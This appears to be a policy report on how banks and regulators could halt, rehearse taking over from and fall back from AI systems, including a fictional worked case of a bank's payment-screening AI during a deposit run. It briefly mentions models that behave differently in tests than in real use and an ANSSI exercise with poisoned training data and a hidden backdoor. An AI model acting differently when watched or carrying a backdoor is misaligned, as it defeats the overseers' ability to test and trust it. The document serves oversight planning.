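Whoever held the power to stop AI traders would need to know which orders came from AI. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee noted in its November assessment that firms will have to establish which system began a transaction, whom it represented and what it was authorised to do. Firms would have to supply that information during the crisis, all in the same format. Gong adds that agents' effect on a market depends on how varied their models and data are and how much technical infrastructure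 they share. Thirty banks using different agents could still all sell at once if those agents ran on the same language model.

The authority would also have to know who would remain in the market after a stop, because stopping AI traders can leave a larger share of the selling without a buyer. For example, if investors want to sell £100 million of a share and others want to buy £80 million, a fifth of the selling has no buyer. If AI traders account for £60 million of the selling and £56 million of the buying, stopping them all leaves £40 million of selling and £24 million of buying, so two-fifths of the remaining selling has no buyer.

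It is also hard to tell whether AI is at fault. Korea's rules do not require anyone to know why prices are falling, but a stop reserved for faulty AI would require a diagnosis. Knight's engineers could not diagnose their own router in 45 minutes. A trigger based on something a regulator can measure, such as an unusual share of sales coming from agents, may be more practical.

### The case against a market-wide stop

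If traders expect a halt, they have a reason to sell before it begins. Suppose an agent holds £10 million of shares in a market close to the limit that triggers a halt. Selling now would lower the price it receives by 0.5%, a cost of £50,000. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that the market will halt and reopen 3% lower, an expected loss of £90,000. The agent therefore sells, and if hundreds of others make the same calculation, their sales trigger the halt.

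Something like this may have happened in Taiwan on 6 November 2026, shortly before the government restricted short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Goldman Sachs' trading desk in Asia said that clients were discussing a possible ban and that the desk had been unusually busy with selling and shorting, according to Freedom Bunker's *Asia's Bailout Brigade* (2026). The website concluded that traders had rushed to act before the ban, but the evidence is weak because the market was falling steeply and many of them would have sold anyway.

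Trading can also move abroad. If British authorities stopped AI agents from selling a company's shares, a bank could sell futures on a share index in Frankfurt or let its New York office trade. The price in London would still fall when the market reopened, and the authorities would no longer see some of the selling. Countries could reduce this problem by acting together, but that would take time to arrange, and the agents could sell a great deal in the meantime.

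A single switch would create new risks. An attacker who gained control of it could stop a whole market, and one false alarm would interrupt every firm at once. Banks might also spend less on their own controls if they expected a regulator to step in. Because so few fully autonomous traders are in use, a regulator would have little experience to draw on when setting the threshold for using the switch.

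A less drastic measure is to reduce forced selling. South Korea tried this on 6 November by suspending a rule that makes brokers sell the shares of investors whose loans are no longer covered, according to Freedom Bunker. People and machines could still trade, but brokers were left with riskier loans.

Regulators could also make agents sell more slowly, which would be a "limit" of the kind Breeden asked about. In simulations with 200 agents, the false report caused a fall of 5% or more in about nine runs in ten when each agent sold everything at once, but in none when each split its sale into four orders over four minutes. With 400 agents, the price fell that far in every run even when they split their orders. Slower selling would give buyers more time, but each firm would still need a loss limit that halts its agents without selling their holdings.

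## Rehearsing a takeover before it is needed

A bank can have a kill switch, a written delegation and a fallback and still not know whether they work together. On 1 December 2026 Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, described a simulation held the month before. Many resilience plans "carefully designed in isolation fell apart when put into practice", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis*. Some firms could not be confident that essential services would survive a severe disruption, partly because they relied on suppliers they had not properly tested. Rathi was talking mainly about cyber attacks and sabotage, but banks have probably practised taking over from their own AI even less.

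### What each kind of test can show

In the earlier example, a lending model decides 4,000 applications a day, while the bank's 25 loan officers can decide 600. The bank could use five kinds of test to find out what would happen if it had to stop the model.

| Test | Steps it exercises | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Assess, decide, notify | Whether the switch works and how fast staff can do the work |
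| Technical test of the switch | Stop, and restart if engineers reconnect the model | Whether anyone would order the stop |
| Live drill | Stop, fall back, restart; all seven steps if it begins with an unannounced fault | How staff would cope after several days |
| Sector-wide simulation | Assess, decide, notify, sometimes restart | Whether each bank's systems would behave as its staff assume |
| Test by hired attackers | Detect, assess, decide, stop | How the bank would handle a fault that nobody caused on purpose |

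In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, managers hear a developing scenario and say what they would do. It costs little and quickly exposes disagreements, for instance between two executives who each think the other decides whether to suspend the model. Regulators use the method too. According to the SEC's *Joint Readout of Principals' Meeting of U.S. and UK Authorities* (2026), five American and British authorities met on 3 September 2026 to talk through the failure of a clearing house, a firm that stands between the two sides of a trade, and to review how they would share information. However, an executive in a discussion exercise can announce a switch to manual review without finding out whether the loan officers still have passwords for the manual system.

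For a technical test, engineers operate the switch and time how long the model takes to stop. They should also check that every waiting application reaches the officers' queue. This test is easy to repeat, and one success shows very little. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a switch that fails about one time in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred successes out of a hundred would lower that figure to about 3%, provided the tests resemble a real stop.

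AI agents make that condition harder to meet. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. This is another reason to block an agent's payments in the payment system itself.

In a live drill, the bank switches the model off for a morning and the officers decide real applications. This is the only test that directly shows whether the fallback can handle the work, but it can harm customers, so a cautious bank might begin with one region. The bank could instead keep the model running and have officers decide a sample of applications without seeing its answers. This is safer but doesn't test the handover, when applications are most likely to go missing.

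Hiring people to attack the bank is the best test of detection, because most of the bank's staff don't know the test is happening. In the UK, these testers work under CBEST, a framework for imitating the methods of real attackers. The Bank of England is updating it as attackers' capabilities change, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Testers could attack the lending model itself, perhaps with forged payslips, but they could not reproduce a recession.

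A bank needs to combine these tests, and at least one should run through all seven steps in order. Citigroup tested its trading controls one system at a time, and the mistaken sale of 2022 went through because of gaps between those controls.

### The British exercises

The UK's sector-wide exercises come from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England co-chairs with UK Finance, the banking trade body. CMORG's members are senior executives from the most important banks, insurers and market infrastructures, according to UK Finance's *Financial sector publishes its collective view systemic risks*. Many hold the chief operations function.

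CMORG keeps a Dynamic Scenario Library, a guide to severe but plausible events that firms use to test whether their important services could continue. Breeden told the Treasury Committee in April that the group's AI Taskforce had published two cyber scenarios, both based on attackers using new AI technologies. A bank could work through either scenario without involving its own lending or fraud models.

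CMORG also runs a simulation called SIMEX every two years. In November 2018, the Treasury, the regulators and 29 of the most important firms and market infrastructures responded in real time to a simulated broad cyber attack. They then had more time to respond in writing to a long outage at a major international bank, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise*. Financial Institutions News' *BoE reports on 2018 cyber simulation exercise* (2019) describes the results as largely positive, but adds that firms differed widely in how willing they were to suspend services, which could have significant knock-on effects.

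That result is directly relevant to people taking over from AI systems. Suppose one bank suspends payments as soon as it doubts its fraud model, while another keeps sending it money. The second bank's customers see payments leave their accounts but not arrive, so they call their own bank, even though its systems are working. Neither bank would discover this problem by rehearsing without the other.

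SIMEX 22 lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to QA Financial's *UK market organises major op resilience exercise*. SIMEX 24 was a rare exercise built around the restart. Its scenario was an infrastructure failure that forced the whole sector to shut down and start again, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector resilience* (2024).

On 8 October 2026, the latest exercise, SIMEX26, simulated the disruption of a global cloud service, according to the Bank of England. Twelve days later, part of Google Cloud failed in London for about eight hours. Revolut's customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, and some customers of Lloyds and HSBC could not log in, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*.

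It would be unfair to expect an exercise to end such a dependence in 12 days, since moving a bank's systems takes much longer. But a security adviser told ITPro that firms would now face difficult conversations about whether their tests had realistically covered the loss of a major provider in a key region. Another commentator asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. The same question applies to a fallback model, which may help after a bad update but not during an outage if it runs in the same data centre as the model it replaces.

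The Bank's own test is the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST). Business Quarter reports that the 2027 edition will include a scenario about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore their services. The Bank has urged boards to use the findings of both SIMEX and CORST, according to WhyMedia's *Bank warns on rising risks despite UK resilience*.

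### Has anyone rehearsed a bank's own AI failing?

No public exercise in the UK appears to have rehearsed people taking over from an AI system. The SIMEX scenarios described above involved a cyber attack, operational and infrastructure failures and a cloud outage, and CMORG's AI scenarios involve attackers. The largest recent American exercise, Quantum Dawn VIII, was similar. About 1,000 people from more than 100 financial institutions, public agencies and other organisations took part in November 2025, according to SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise*. They faced a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a market infrastructure outage and a state-backed cyber attack.

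In all these scenarios, participants can see that something has broken. But a lending model that drifts during a recession keeps running and produces plausible answers, so staff would have to notice the problem before they could respond.

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, came closer with an exercise it prepared for the AI Action Summit in Paris. In the scenario, attackers break into an AI supplier, poison its training data and later trigger a hidden backdoor that makes the model unreliable. Another strand concerns data leaking through an AI office assistant. Players would have to decide what to do about an AI tool they can no longer trust. The exercise was not specifically about banks, and the fault begins with an attack, but a bank could reuse most of the plot by replacing the attackers with a supplier's faulty update.

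Banks may rehearse such failures privately, as the reported American trials of backup processes suggest. The Bank of England also recognises the danger, noting in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when several interact.

Before a bank can rehearse stopping its AI, it has to know what AI it uses, because the exercise will miss any agent that a department installed without telling anyone. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, said banks need to know about internal agents and suppliers' tools as well as customer-facing systems (ESRB (2026)).

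### The Treasury Committee's request

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests to better prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. Replying in April, Breeden accepted that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI, but did not promise a separate AI test. The Bank would use its own scenario analysis to make sure its broader stress tests covered a wide range of AI outcomes, and it was adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests.

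In July the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), told the Committee that these tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once. The Bank was also considering whether to expect stronger recovery options for the most critical systems, such as a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service. In November the regulators published draft guidance that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without relying on backups that an attacker may have corrupted (The Paypers, *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*, 2026). To rebuild an AI model this way, a bank would also need a clean copy of the model's training data.

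Besides the 2027 CORST, the Bank planned a December 2026 exercise on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous frontier-AI incidents. AI turmoil is also one option for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, which studies how banks, investors and other firms affect one another under stress. The Bank had not decided by late October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current system-wide scenario already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

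The Bank has done much of what the Committee asked on cyber attacks, but far less on faulty AI inside banks. It has a reasonable case for putting cyber attacks first. In its survey with the FCA, 88% of firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Attacks are also easier to test across a sector because the same scenario can be used for every firm, whereas banks use different AI models that would fail in different ways.

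Although banks use different models, the same scenario could work equally well for a simple statistical model and a language model if it specified only the outcome. For example, the Bank might tell each firm that its most important lending model has been giving wrong answers since Thursday, that the supplier can't say why, and that nobody may use the model until Tuesday. Each bank would then have to work out which model that is, who has the authority to stop it, and how many applications its staff could handle over the weekend.

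Publishing the results would make such a test more useful to banks that did not take part. *Stress Test of Operational Resilience*, from Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, describes a possible format, in which a sector-wide test produced shared findings for everyone and individual reports for seven participants. Banks are more likely to be frank about a switch that failed if the details stay in a private report.

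### What DORA requires and leaves out

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and most other financial firms to test their computer systems. At least once a year, a bank must test every system that supports a critical or important function. It can use scenario-based, performance and end-to-end tests, among other methods. The bank must also test its continuity and recovery plans each year and after substantial changes to those systems. These tests must include a switch from its main infrastructure to its backups.

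Banks that the authorities select must also have skilled attackers test the live systems that customers use, in an exercise similar to CBEST, normally at least every three years. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that officials at a June 2026 conference thought cyber stress tests had helped banks' managers understand the risks, although boards still needed more expertise.

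An AI system that approves loans would normally fall under these duties, because lending is an important function and the model runs on the bank's computers. DORA therefore partly fills a gap in the AI Act, which does not require banks to rehearse stopping the system. If the model's server fails, a bank that complies with DORA should have practised starting a replacement.

DORA is mainly about the security and availability of technology. A model that has drifted can be secure and available but still give wrong answers, and switching to a backup server would produce the same ones. The law also sets no minimum for what people must achieve when they take over from a model. A bank could pass its annual recovery test in 20 minutes and still not know how few applications its loan officers can decide on their own.

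A bank could close this gap without a new law by adding one scenario to its yearly test, in which the main model and its copy are both unusable and the bank has to continue with only fixed rules and people.

### Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

A takeover often begins when a reviewer notices that the AI system is wrong. Breeden said in June that having a person in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. Experiments suggest that human review is unreliable even where it is feasible.

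The most relevant study is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), in which Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave AI recommendations to 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany who made lending or hiring decisions. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated and others from an AI designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

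The reviewers saw one case at a time, which made discrimination hard to recognise, because a woman who was refused may have had a weak application. A bank would be more likely to catch this fault by comparing refusal rates for men and women every week. In interviews, participants also said they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI. A drill can test whether officers know that guidance.

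Medicine has clearer figures on plain errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
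| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The sample was small, and rating an X-ray differs from checking a loan. Still, the order of the cases resembles the start of a crisis at a bank, when a model that has been right for months begins to fail. A bank that keeps its best loan officers on difficult cases and gives routine review to new staff may have the wrong people checking the model.

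Human review can work better when people are better at the task than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

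This is encouraging for a takeover, which happens because the AI has become less reliable than the bank's staff. It also suggests telling reviewers as soon as the bank has doubts about the AI. A loan officer who knows that the model is misreading the accounts of self-employed applicants can look for that error. Hiding the model's recommendation until the officer has decided would be safer still, but slower.

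### Skills that fade

Staff who rarely do a task themselves may also do it worse when the AI stops working. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

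A fall of six percentage points within months is large. The researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the fall does not prove that the AI caused it, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the change. But officers at a bank that has used a lending model for five years have had far longer to lose practice.

Without practice, some skills fade faster than others. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

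If banking is similar, a loan officer may remember how to enter an application long after losing the ability to judge an odd set of accounts. A drill made up of simple applications would not reveal that loss, so the bank should include cases that require judgement, such as a builder whose income halved last year because of an injury. The 25 officers could also stay in practice by each deciding two applications a day without the model, which would take 40 minutes per person.

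### What a drill should measure

A useful drill produces figures that the bank can compare with limits it set beforehand. The main figures are how long it takes to decide on a takeover, how long it takes to stop the AI system, how much work the fallback completes and how many errors it makes.

The time to decide runs from the first alert to the order to stop, including any minutes spent looking for someone with the authority to give it. The time to stop runs from the order to the model's last decision or, for an agent, should run to the agent's last action, including any payments it had already scheduled. The person running the drill should take these times from system records, because staff busy with an incident remember them badly.

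Suppose the lending model handles its 4,000 applications over an eight-hour day, or 500 an hour. In a drill, the bank introduces a fault into a copy of the model, which receives the same applications but sends no answers to customers. The monitor raises an alert after 12 minutes, staff take 38 minutes to decide to stop the model, and stopping it takes 3 more. In a real incident, the faulty model would have made about 440 decisions in those 53 minutes. Rechecking them at 20 minutes each would take 147 hours, or more than 18 officers working a full day. This would occupy most of the staff meant to handle new applications.

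*When One Technology Provider Fails, How Many Banks Can Still Pay?*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about shared technology failures, proposes a good measure of the fallback's output. Exercises would measure "safe-payment throughput", the number and value of legitimate payments that banks complete without weakening the required controls. The condition about controls is important because a bank could process every payment by switching off its checks. The equivalent for lending is the number of applications that officers decide correctly, with the usual evidence.

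Measuring speed and errors separately can mislead. At 20 minutes per application, the 25 officers decide 75 an hour. If 4% of those decisions are wrong, they make 3 errors an hour. Suppose a manager tells them to take 12 minutes instead. They decide 125 an hour, but the error rate rises to 16%, or 20 errors an hour. The extra 50 decisions come with 17 extra errors. The bank would probably do better to let those 50 applicants wait.

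The bank can measure errors by planting old or invented applications in the queue and removing them before any money moves. Some of these should deserve approval, because frightened officers may refuse everyone. Using more cases gives a more precise estimate. If officers get 8 out of 10 right, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. With 40 right out of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%.

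A one-morning drill will make the fallback look better than it is, since people are fresh and know they can go home afterwards. Running one drill into a second day would show how quickly output falls. The bank should also hold some drills without warning, at night or on a public holiday, at least for the steps up to stopping the AI system.

Drills have to be frequent enough to keep up with staff turnover. If a fifth of the loan officers leave each year and the bank holds a drill every two years, about 36% of the team will never have taken part by the time the next one begins. With a yearly drill, the figure is 20%.

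## A worked case: payment screening during a run on deposits

Alder Bank, a fictional bank in the euro area, uses an AI system to screen payments for fraud. One Thursday morning, its customers start moving their money out. All of Alder's figures, including its time limits, are also fictional. The figures for actual banks, such as Silicon Valley Bank, and the reporting deadlines in EU law are real.

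### How fast a run can move

On 8 March 2023 the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, announced that the bank had sold investments at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits, according to the US central bank's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). They had asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of deposits. Regulators closed the bank that day.

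*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses confidential payments data to identify 22 American banks that had a run that month, although only SVB and Signature Bank failed because of one. Some of the 22 lost 10% of their assets in a single day. The outflows stopped on 14 March after two highly unusual days, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog. Runs can also be slower. The paper cites a study of three Italian banks that lost an average of 3% of their deposits over about four weeks. But Alder has to plan for a two-day run, which leaves no time to recruit or train anyone after it begins.

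In the worked case, the number of payments doubles, which is harsher than what happened in 2023. Payments leaving the banks that suffered runs that year rose much more in value than in number, because a few very large depositors moved most of the money. Cipriani and colleagues found almost no sign of ordinary households running, though they could not rule out that slower household runs would have followed if the government had not guaranteed deposits at the two failed banks.

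A run by large depositors would give Alder a shorter queue with more money in it. Suppose payments rise by only 10%, to 3.3 million a day, and the AI refers 0.6% of them to staff. That is 19,800 payments, or 4,800 more than staff can clear. If 2,000 of those 4,800 are company withdrawals averaging €2 million each, then €4 billion is stuck, and some of the companies may be unable to pay wages. Alder should therefore measure its queue in euros as well as in payments.

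### Three ways to respond

On a normal day, Alder's AI screens 3 million payments and refers 0.5%, or 15,000, to 300 staff, who clear 50 each and have no spare capacity. During the run, payments double to 6 million a day. The AI has learned that a large, sudden transfer to a new recipient is often fraud, so it now refers 2% of payments, or 120,000 a day.

| Response | Payments to review each day | Staff needed | Added to the backlog each day by 300 staff |
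|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI running | 120,000 | 2,400 | 105,000 |
| Switch it off and review everything by hand | 6,000,000 | 120,000 | 5,985,000 |
| Fall back to fixed rules | 18,000 | 360 | 3,000 |

If nobody decides anything, the AI stays on. After two days, 210,000 payments are waiting for review, which is 14 days' work even if no new ones arrive. Most fraud is held in the queue and does no harm, but more than 99% of the payments the AI refers are genuine.

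The bank's treasurer, who must find the cash for every withdrawal, might prefer to leave the queue in place. If the delayed payments average €5,000, the queue keeps €525 million a day inside the bank. But leaving it there would amount to an unauthorised freeze on withdrawals, and could easily make the run worse. SVB's customers were already speculating on social media about whether the bank was solvent. Under Alder's procedure, the treasurer therefore hears about the queue but has no vote on how to clear it.

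Alder has far too few people to review every payment by hand. It could switch the AI off and let every payment through, but criminals would soon notice. It could also keep the AI and refer only the 15,000 payments with the highest fraud scores. This needs no fallback, but it relies on the AI's ranking, which has gone wrong. Most of those 15,000 payments could be genuine withdrawals of savings.

The fixed rules refer 0.3% of payments, or 18,000. The usual staff clear 15,000, and another 60 people, who must already know the work, clear the remaining 3,000. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman ask whether banks now have the staff and skills to run their manual fallbacks at scale. They point out that banks have cut back older manual and rules-based routes as they reorganised work around AI.

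The figure of 60 also depends on every assumption holding. If the rules refer 0.4% of payments, Alder needs 180 extra people. If payments triple and the rules still refer 0.3%, it needs 240. If tired staff clear only 45 payments each a day, it needs 100. Training about 180 reserves seems a reasonable compromise, though no published guidance gives a number. Alder should not take them all from branches and call centres, which will be busy with worried customers. Staff who arrange mortgages may be easier to spare for two days.

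### The fraud that simpler rules miss

Alder's fallback has four rules. The figures are for one day of the run, and each payment counts only under the first rule it breaks.

| Rule | Payments referred |
|---|---|
| More than €20,000 to a recipient the customer has never paid, unless the account is in the customer's own name | 8,000 |
| More than €20,000 in a day from one personal account, split between new recipients | 3,000 |
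| Any payment to a new recipient within 48 hours of a change of password or phone | 5,000 |
| Any payment to an account linked to earlier fraud | 2,000 |

In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Cipriani and colleagues describe depositors fleeing to the largest banks and out of the banking system. Many of Alder's customers would be paying into accounts they had never used before, so without its exception the first rule would repeat the AI's mistake. If removing the exception doubled referrals to 36,000, Alder would need 420 extra staff. A criminal could exploit the exception by opening an account in the victim's name, which is one reason to keep the third rule.

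Suppose criminals attempt 1,200 fraudulent payments, averaging €2,000 each, on one day of the run. The AI refers 80% of them to staff, and the rules refer 50%. If staff recognise every fraud they review, the AI misses 240 frauds and the rules miss 600, a difference of 360 frauds, or €720,000 a day. Experiments on human oversight give good reason to doubt that staff would recognise every fraud.

In return, 105,000 payments a day are no longer delayed. Alder loses about €7 to extra fraud for each delay it avoids, which seems cheap when the payment may be someone's rent. That cost could rise, because a run helps criminals who phone people, pretend to be from the bank and tell them to move their savings to a "safe account". If attempts rose fivefold, the extra fraud would cost €3.6 million a day, or about €34 for each delay avoided. The fallback would probably still be the better choice, but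 Alder would want more reviewers and stricter rules.

Sixty extra reviewers cost €15,000 a day, at €250 each, and can check another 3,000 payments. They cover their cost if they find eight frauds among those payments.

### Who acts, and when

Alder's procedure has three levels. To "stop" the AI here means to switch to the fixed rules, so payments continue.

| Level | Trigger | Who may act | Who acts if there is no answer | Action |
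|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The AI refers more than 0.8% of payments for five minutes, or another bank fails | Shift leader | Second shift leader, after 2 minutes | Check a sample of 100 referred payments, call in the reserves, warn the treasurer |
| Restrain | 3,000 payments waiting, or two hours' work | Duty manager | Shift leader, after 3 minutes | Release new payments under €500 to recipients the customer has paid before |
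| Stop | 6,000 payments waiting, and fewer than 10 frauds in the sample | Head of payments | Head of fraud risk after 5 minutes, then the duty manager after 10 | Switch to the fixed rules |

The structure has some support in published guidance. In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms define triggers for moving between forms of human oversight, based on performance or user requests. It also suggested limiting an AI system to lower-risk work until concerns ease, and recording who is responsible for oversight in a matrix much like this table. The thresholds and minutes are Alder's own judgement. The trigger for another bank's failure is too, but there is evidence to support it. On 10 March 2023, most of the outflows from the run banks came after the authorities announced that SVB had failed.

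Alder checks a sample of 100 referred payments to find out whether the AI is misreading payments or catching a real attack. On a normal day about 3 in 100 referred payments are fraudulent, and in the run about 1 in 100. If criminals were attacking Alder and the AI was catching them, the figure might be 75 in 100. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 1% from 3% reliably, but easily large enough to distinguish either from 75%. Fifty reviewers taking two payments each would finish in about 20 minutes. If they find 10 or more frauds, Alder leaves the AI on and treats the queue as a fraud attack.

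Suppose Alder handles its payments evenly over ten hours and the run begins suddenly at 9:00. The AI refers 200 payments a minute and staff clear 25, so the queue grows by 175 a minute.

- 9:05: The watch trigger trips, and the shift leader starts the sample.
- 9:17: The queue reaches 3,000. The duty manager orders the restraint, which takes effect at 9:20 with 3,500 payments waiting. It releases 40% of the payments the AI would have held, so the queue now grows by 95 a minute.
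- 9:25: The sample shows one fraud in 100.
- 9:46: The queue reaches 6,000, and the duty manager telephones the head of payments.
- 9:56: The head of payments orders the switch.
- 10:00: The fixed rules take over with 7,300 payments waiting.

Without the restraint, 10,500 payments would be waiting at 10:00.

### If the head of payments cannot be reached

Senior people are harder to reach during a run because many are in emergency meetings about cash or on the phone with the supervisor. The duty manager tries to reach the head of payments for five minutes, then the head of fraud risk for another five. At 9:56 the right to decide passes to the duty manager, who has already seen the sample, and the switch still happens at 10:00.

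If the head of payments were the only person who could order the switch, and was in a meeting until just before noon, the queue would grow by another 11,400 payments, to 18,700, by the time the switch happened at noon. The duty manager may order the switch because it does not stop payments. Only the chief executive and board may halt all payments, in contact with the authorities.

Alder also has an automatic switch in case nobody answers. It moves screening to the fixed rules when 9,000 payments are waiting, which would happen at about 10:18. A criminal could exploit this by flooding the AI with odd-looking payments to force the bank onto the weaker rules. Staff therefore have half an hour after the stop trigger to check the sample, and any of the three people who may order the stop can cancel the automatic switch if they find an attack.

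### Payments already in the queue

At 10:00 Alder's systems run the 7,300 waiting payments through the fixed rules. If the rules refer a tenth of them, 730 stay in the queue and the bank can release the other 6,570. Reviewers finish any payment they have already opened. Staff recheck the payments they refused after 9:00, since a reviewer may have trusted a misleading score. Payments scheduled for later go through the rules when they fall due.

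Releasing 6,570 payments at once sends out about €33 million, so the duty manager tells the treasurer first. Alder cannot count on incoming payments to cover the sum. Cipriani and colleagues found that on Monday 13 March 2023 the largest American banks reduced their payments to banks facing runs, but not to other banks.

Some customers will have sent a delayed payment a second time. If one in twenty did so, about 365 of the waiting payments would have a duplicate. Alder's systems should look for payments with the same customer, recipient, amount and date, and get the customer's confirmation before sending both.

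Alder also has to decide whose payment goes first. Wages and house purchases have a good claim to priority, and the remaining payments should go in the order they arrived. Relationship managers must not be able to move a favoured client up the queue. Fairness matters more in a run than after an ordinary outage, because the money may run out before the last payments are made.

The rules refer 1,800 payments an hour, and the usual staff clear 1,500. If the 60 reserves arrive at 13:00, the queue will have grown from 730 to 1,630. After that, staff keep pace with new referrals and need a little under an hour of overtime to clear what is left in the queue.

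### What customers hear

People interviewed by the Federal Reserve OIG thought SVB's parent company would have done better to announce completed actions than intentions. Alder should likewise tell customers at 10:05 that it has changed its checks and released most of the delayed payments, rather than announce at 9:30 that it hopes to improve the checks.

A customer whose payment is on hold gets a separate message. It says that the money is in the account and the payment is waiting for a fraud check, gives a time when the customer can expect an answer, and warns that sending the payment again will cause further delay. It also says that Alder never asks anyone to move money to a "safe account". The message does not reveal the fixed rules, because a criminal who knew about the €20,000 limit would send €19,000 instead. It makes no promise about the bank's finances, because the fraud team knows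 nothing about them.

Customers will want to talk to a person. The Reserve Bank of India suggested in its June draft that people dealing with an AI system should be able to switch to a human on request. Alder uses a recorded message for general questions and keeps its call-centre staff for people with urgent payments.

### When the supervisor must hear

Under DORA a bank must also report major incidents to its supervisor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the thresholds, refers to operational incidents that affect payments at banks as well as technology incidents. Alder would therefore be unwise to assume that the duty doesn't apply when a model misclassifies genuine withdrawals, even though this may not look like a technology incident.

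An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of the regulation's other thresholds. A successful break-in that may cause data losses doesn't need to meet a second threshold. Payments are a critical service for a bank. Alder has 2 million customers and handles payments worth €3 billion on an average day. The table shows the position on the first day.

| Threshold | Alder switches to the rules at 10:00 | Alder leaves the AI running |
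|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of customers, or more than 100,000 | No, about 8,000 | No, about 95,000, but yes on the second day |
| More than 10% of the average daily number of payments | No, 8,800 against 300,000 | No, 120,000 against 300,000 |
| More than 10% of their average daily value | No, €44 million against €300 million | Yes, €600 million |
| Media coverage or repeated complaints from different customers | Yes | Yes |
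| More than 2 hours of full or partial downtime | Probably, because some payments wait longer | Yes |
| Costs likely to exceed €100,000 | Yes, mainly extra fraud | Probably, mainly compensation |

The first three rows belong to a single criterion, so meeting more than one of them still counts only once. Alder's incident is major even if the bank follows its procedure well, because complaints meet one threshold and costs meet another. The costs include overtime, extra staff and thefts for which the bank is liable, so Alder would pass the €100,000 threshold if it had to bear about a seventh of the day's extra fraud.

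*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. The first notice is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of it. Alder became aware at 9:05 on Thursday and classifies the incident as major at 11:00, so its notice is due by 15:00. If it sends the notice at 14:00, an intermediate report is due within 72 hours, by 14:00 on Sunday. Banks get no extra time for weekends on the first notice or the intermediate report. Alder must update the intermediate report when normal service returns, and the final report is due within a month of the latest update. If that day falls on a weekend or bank holiday, the final report may arrive by noon on the next working day.

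A bank that takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major still has four hours from that classification to report it. This is fair to a bank that learns something new, but it could also tempt a bank to delay classifying the incident. Alder therefore gives its incident manager an hour after any stop to classify the incident, which is stricter than the law.

The first notice is short and covers how and when the bank found the problem, which thresholds the problem met, and whether the bank has activated its continuity plan. Most of this information is in the duty manager's log. Different people should write the notice and talk to the supervisor about the bank's cash, because both jobs are urgent on the same afternoon.

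### Restarting the AI

Alder keeps the AI off until the bank has had two normal working days in a row, because a quiet weekend is weak evidence that a run has ended. In March 2023, 19 American banks had runs on the Monday even though the authorities had announced on Sunday that they would guarantee deposits at SVB and Signature.

The head of payments and the head of fraud risk must both approve the restart. They rely on tests by staff who did not build the model, as the Reserve Bank of India draft advises. The two-signature requirement and the four tests below are Alder's judgement.

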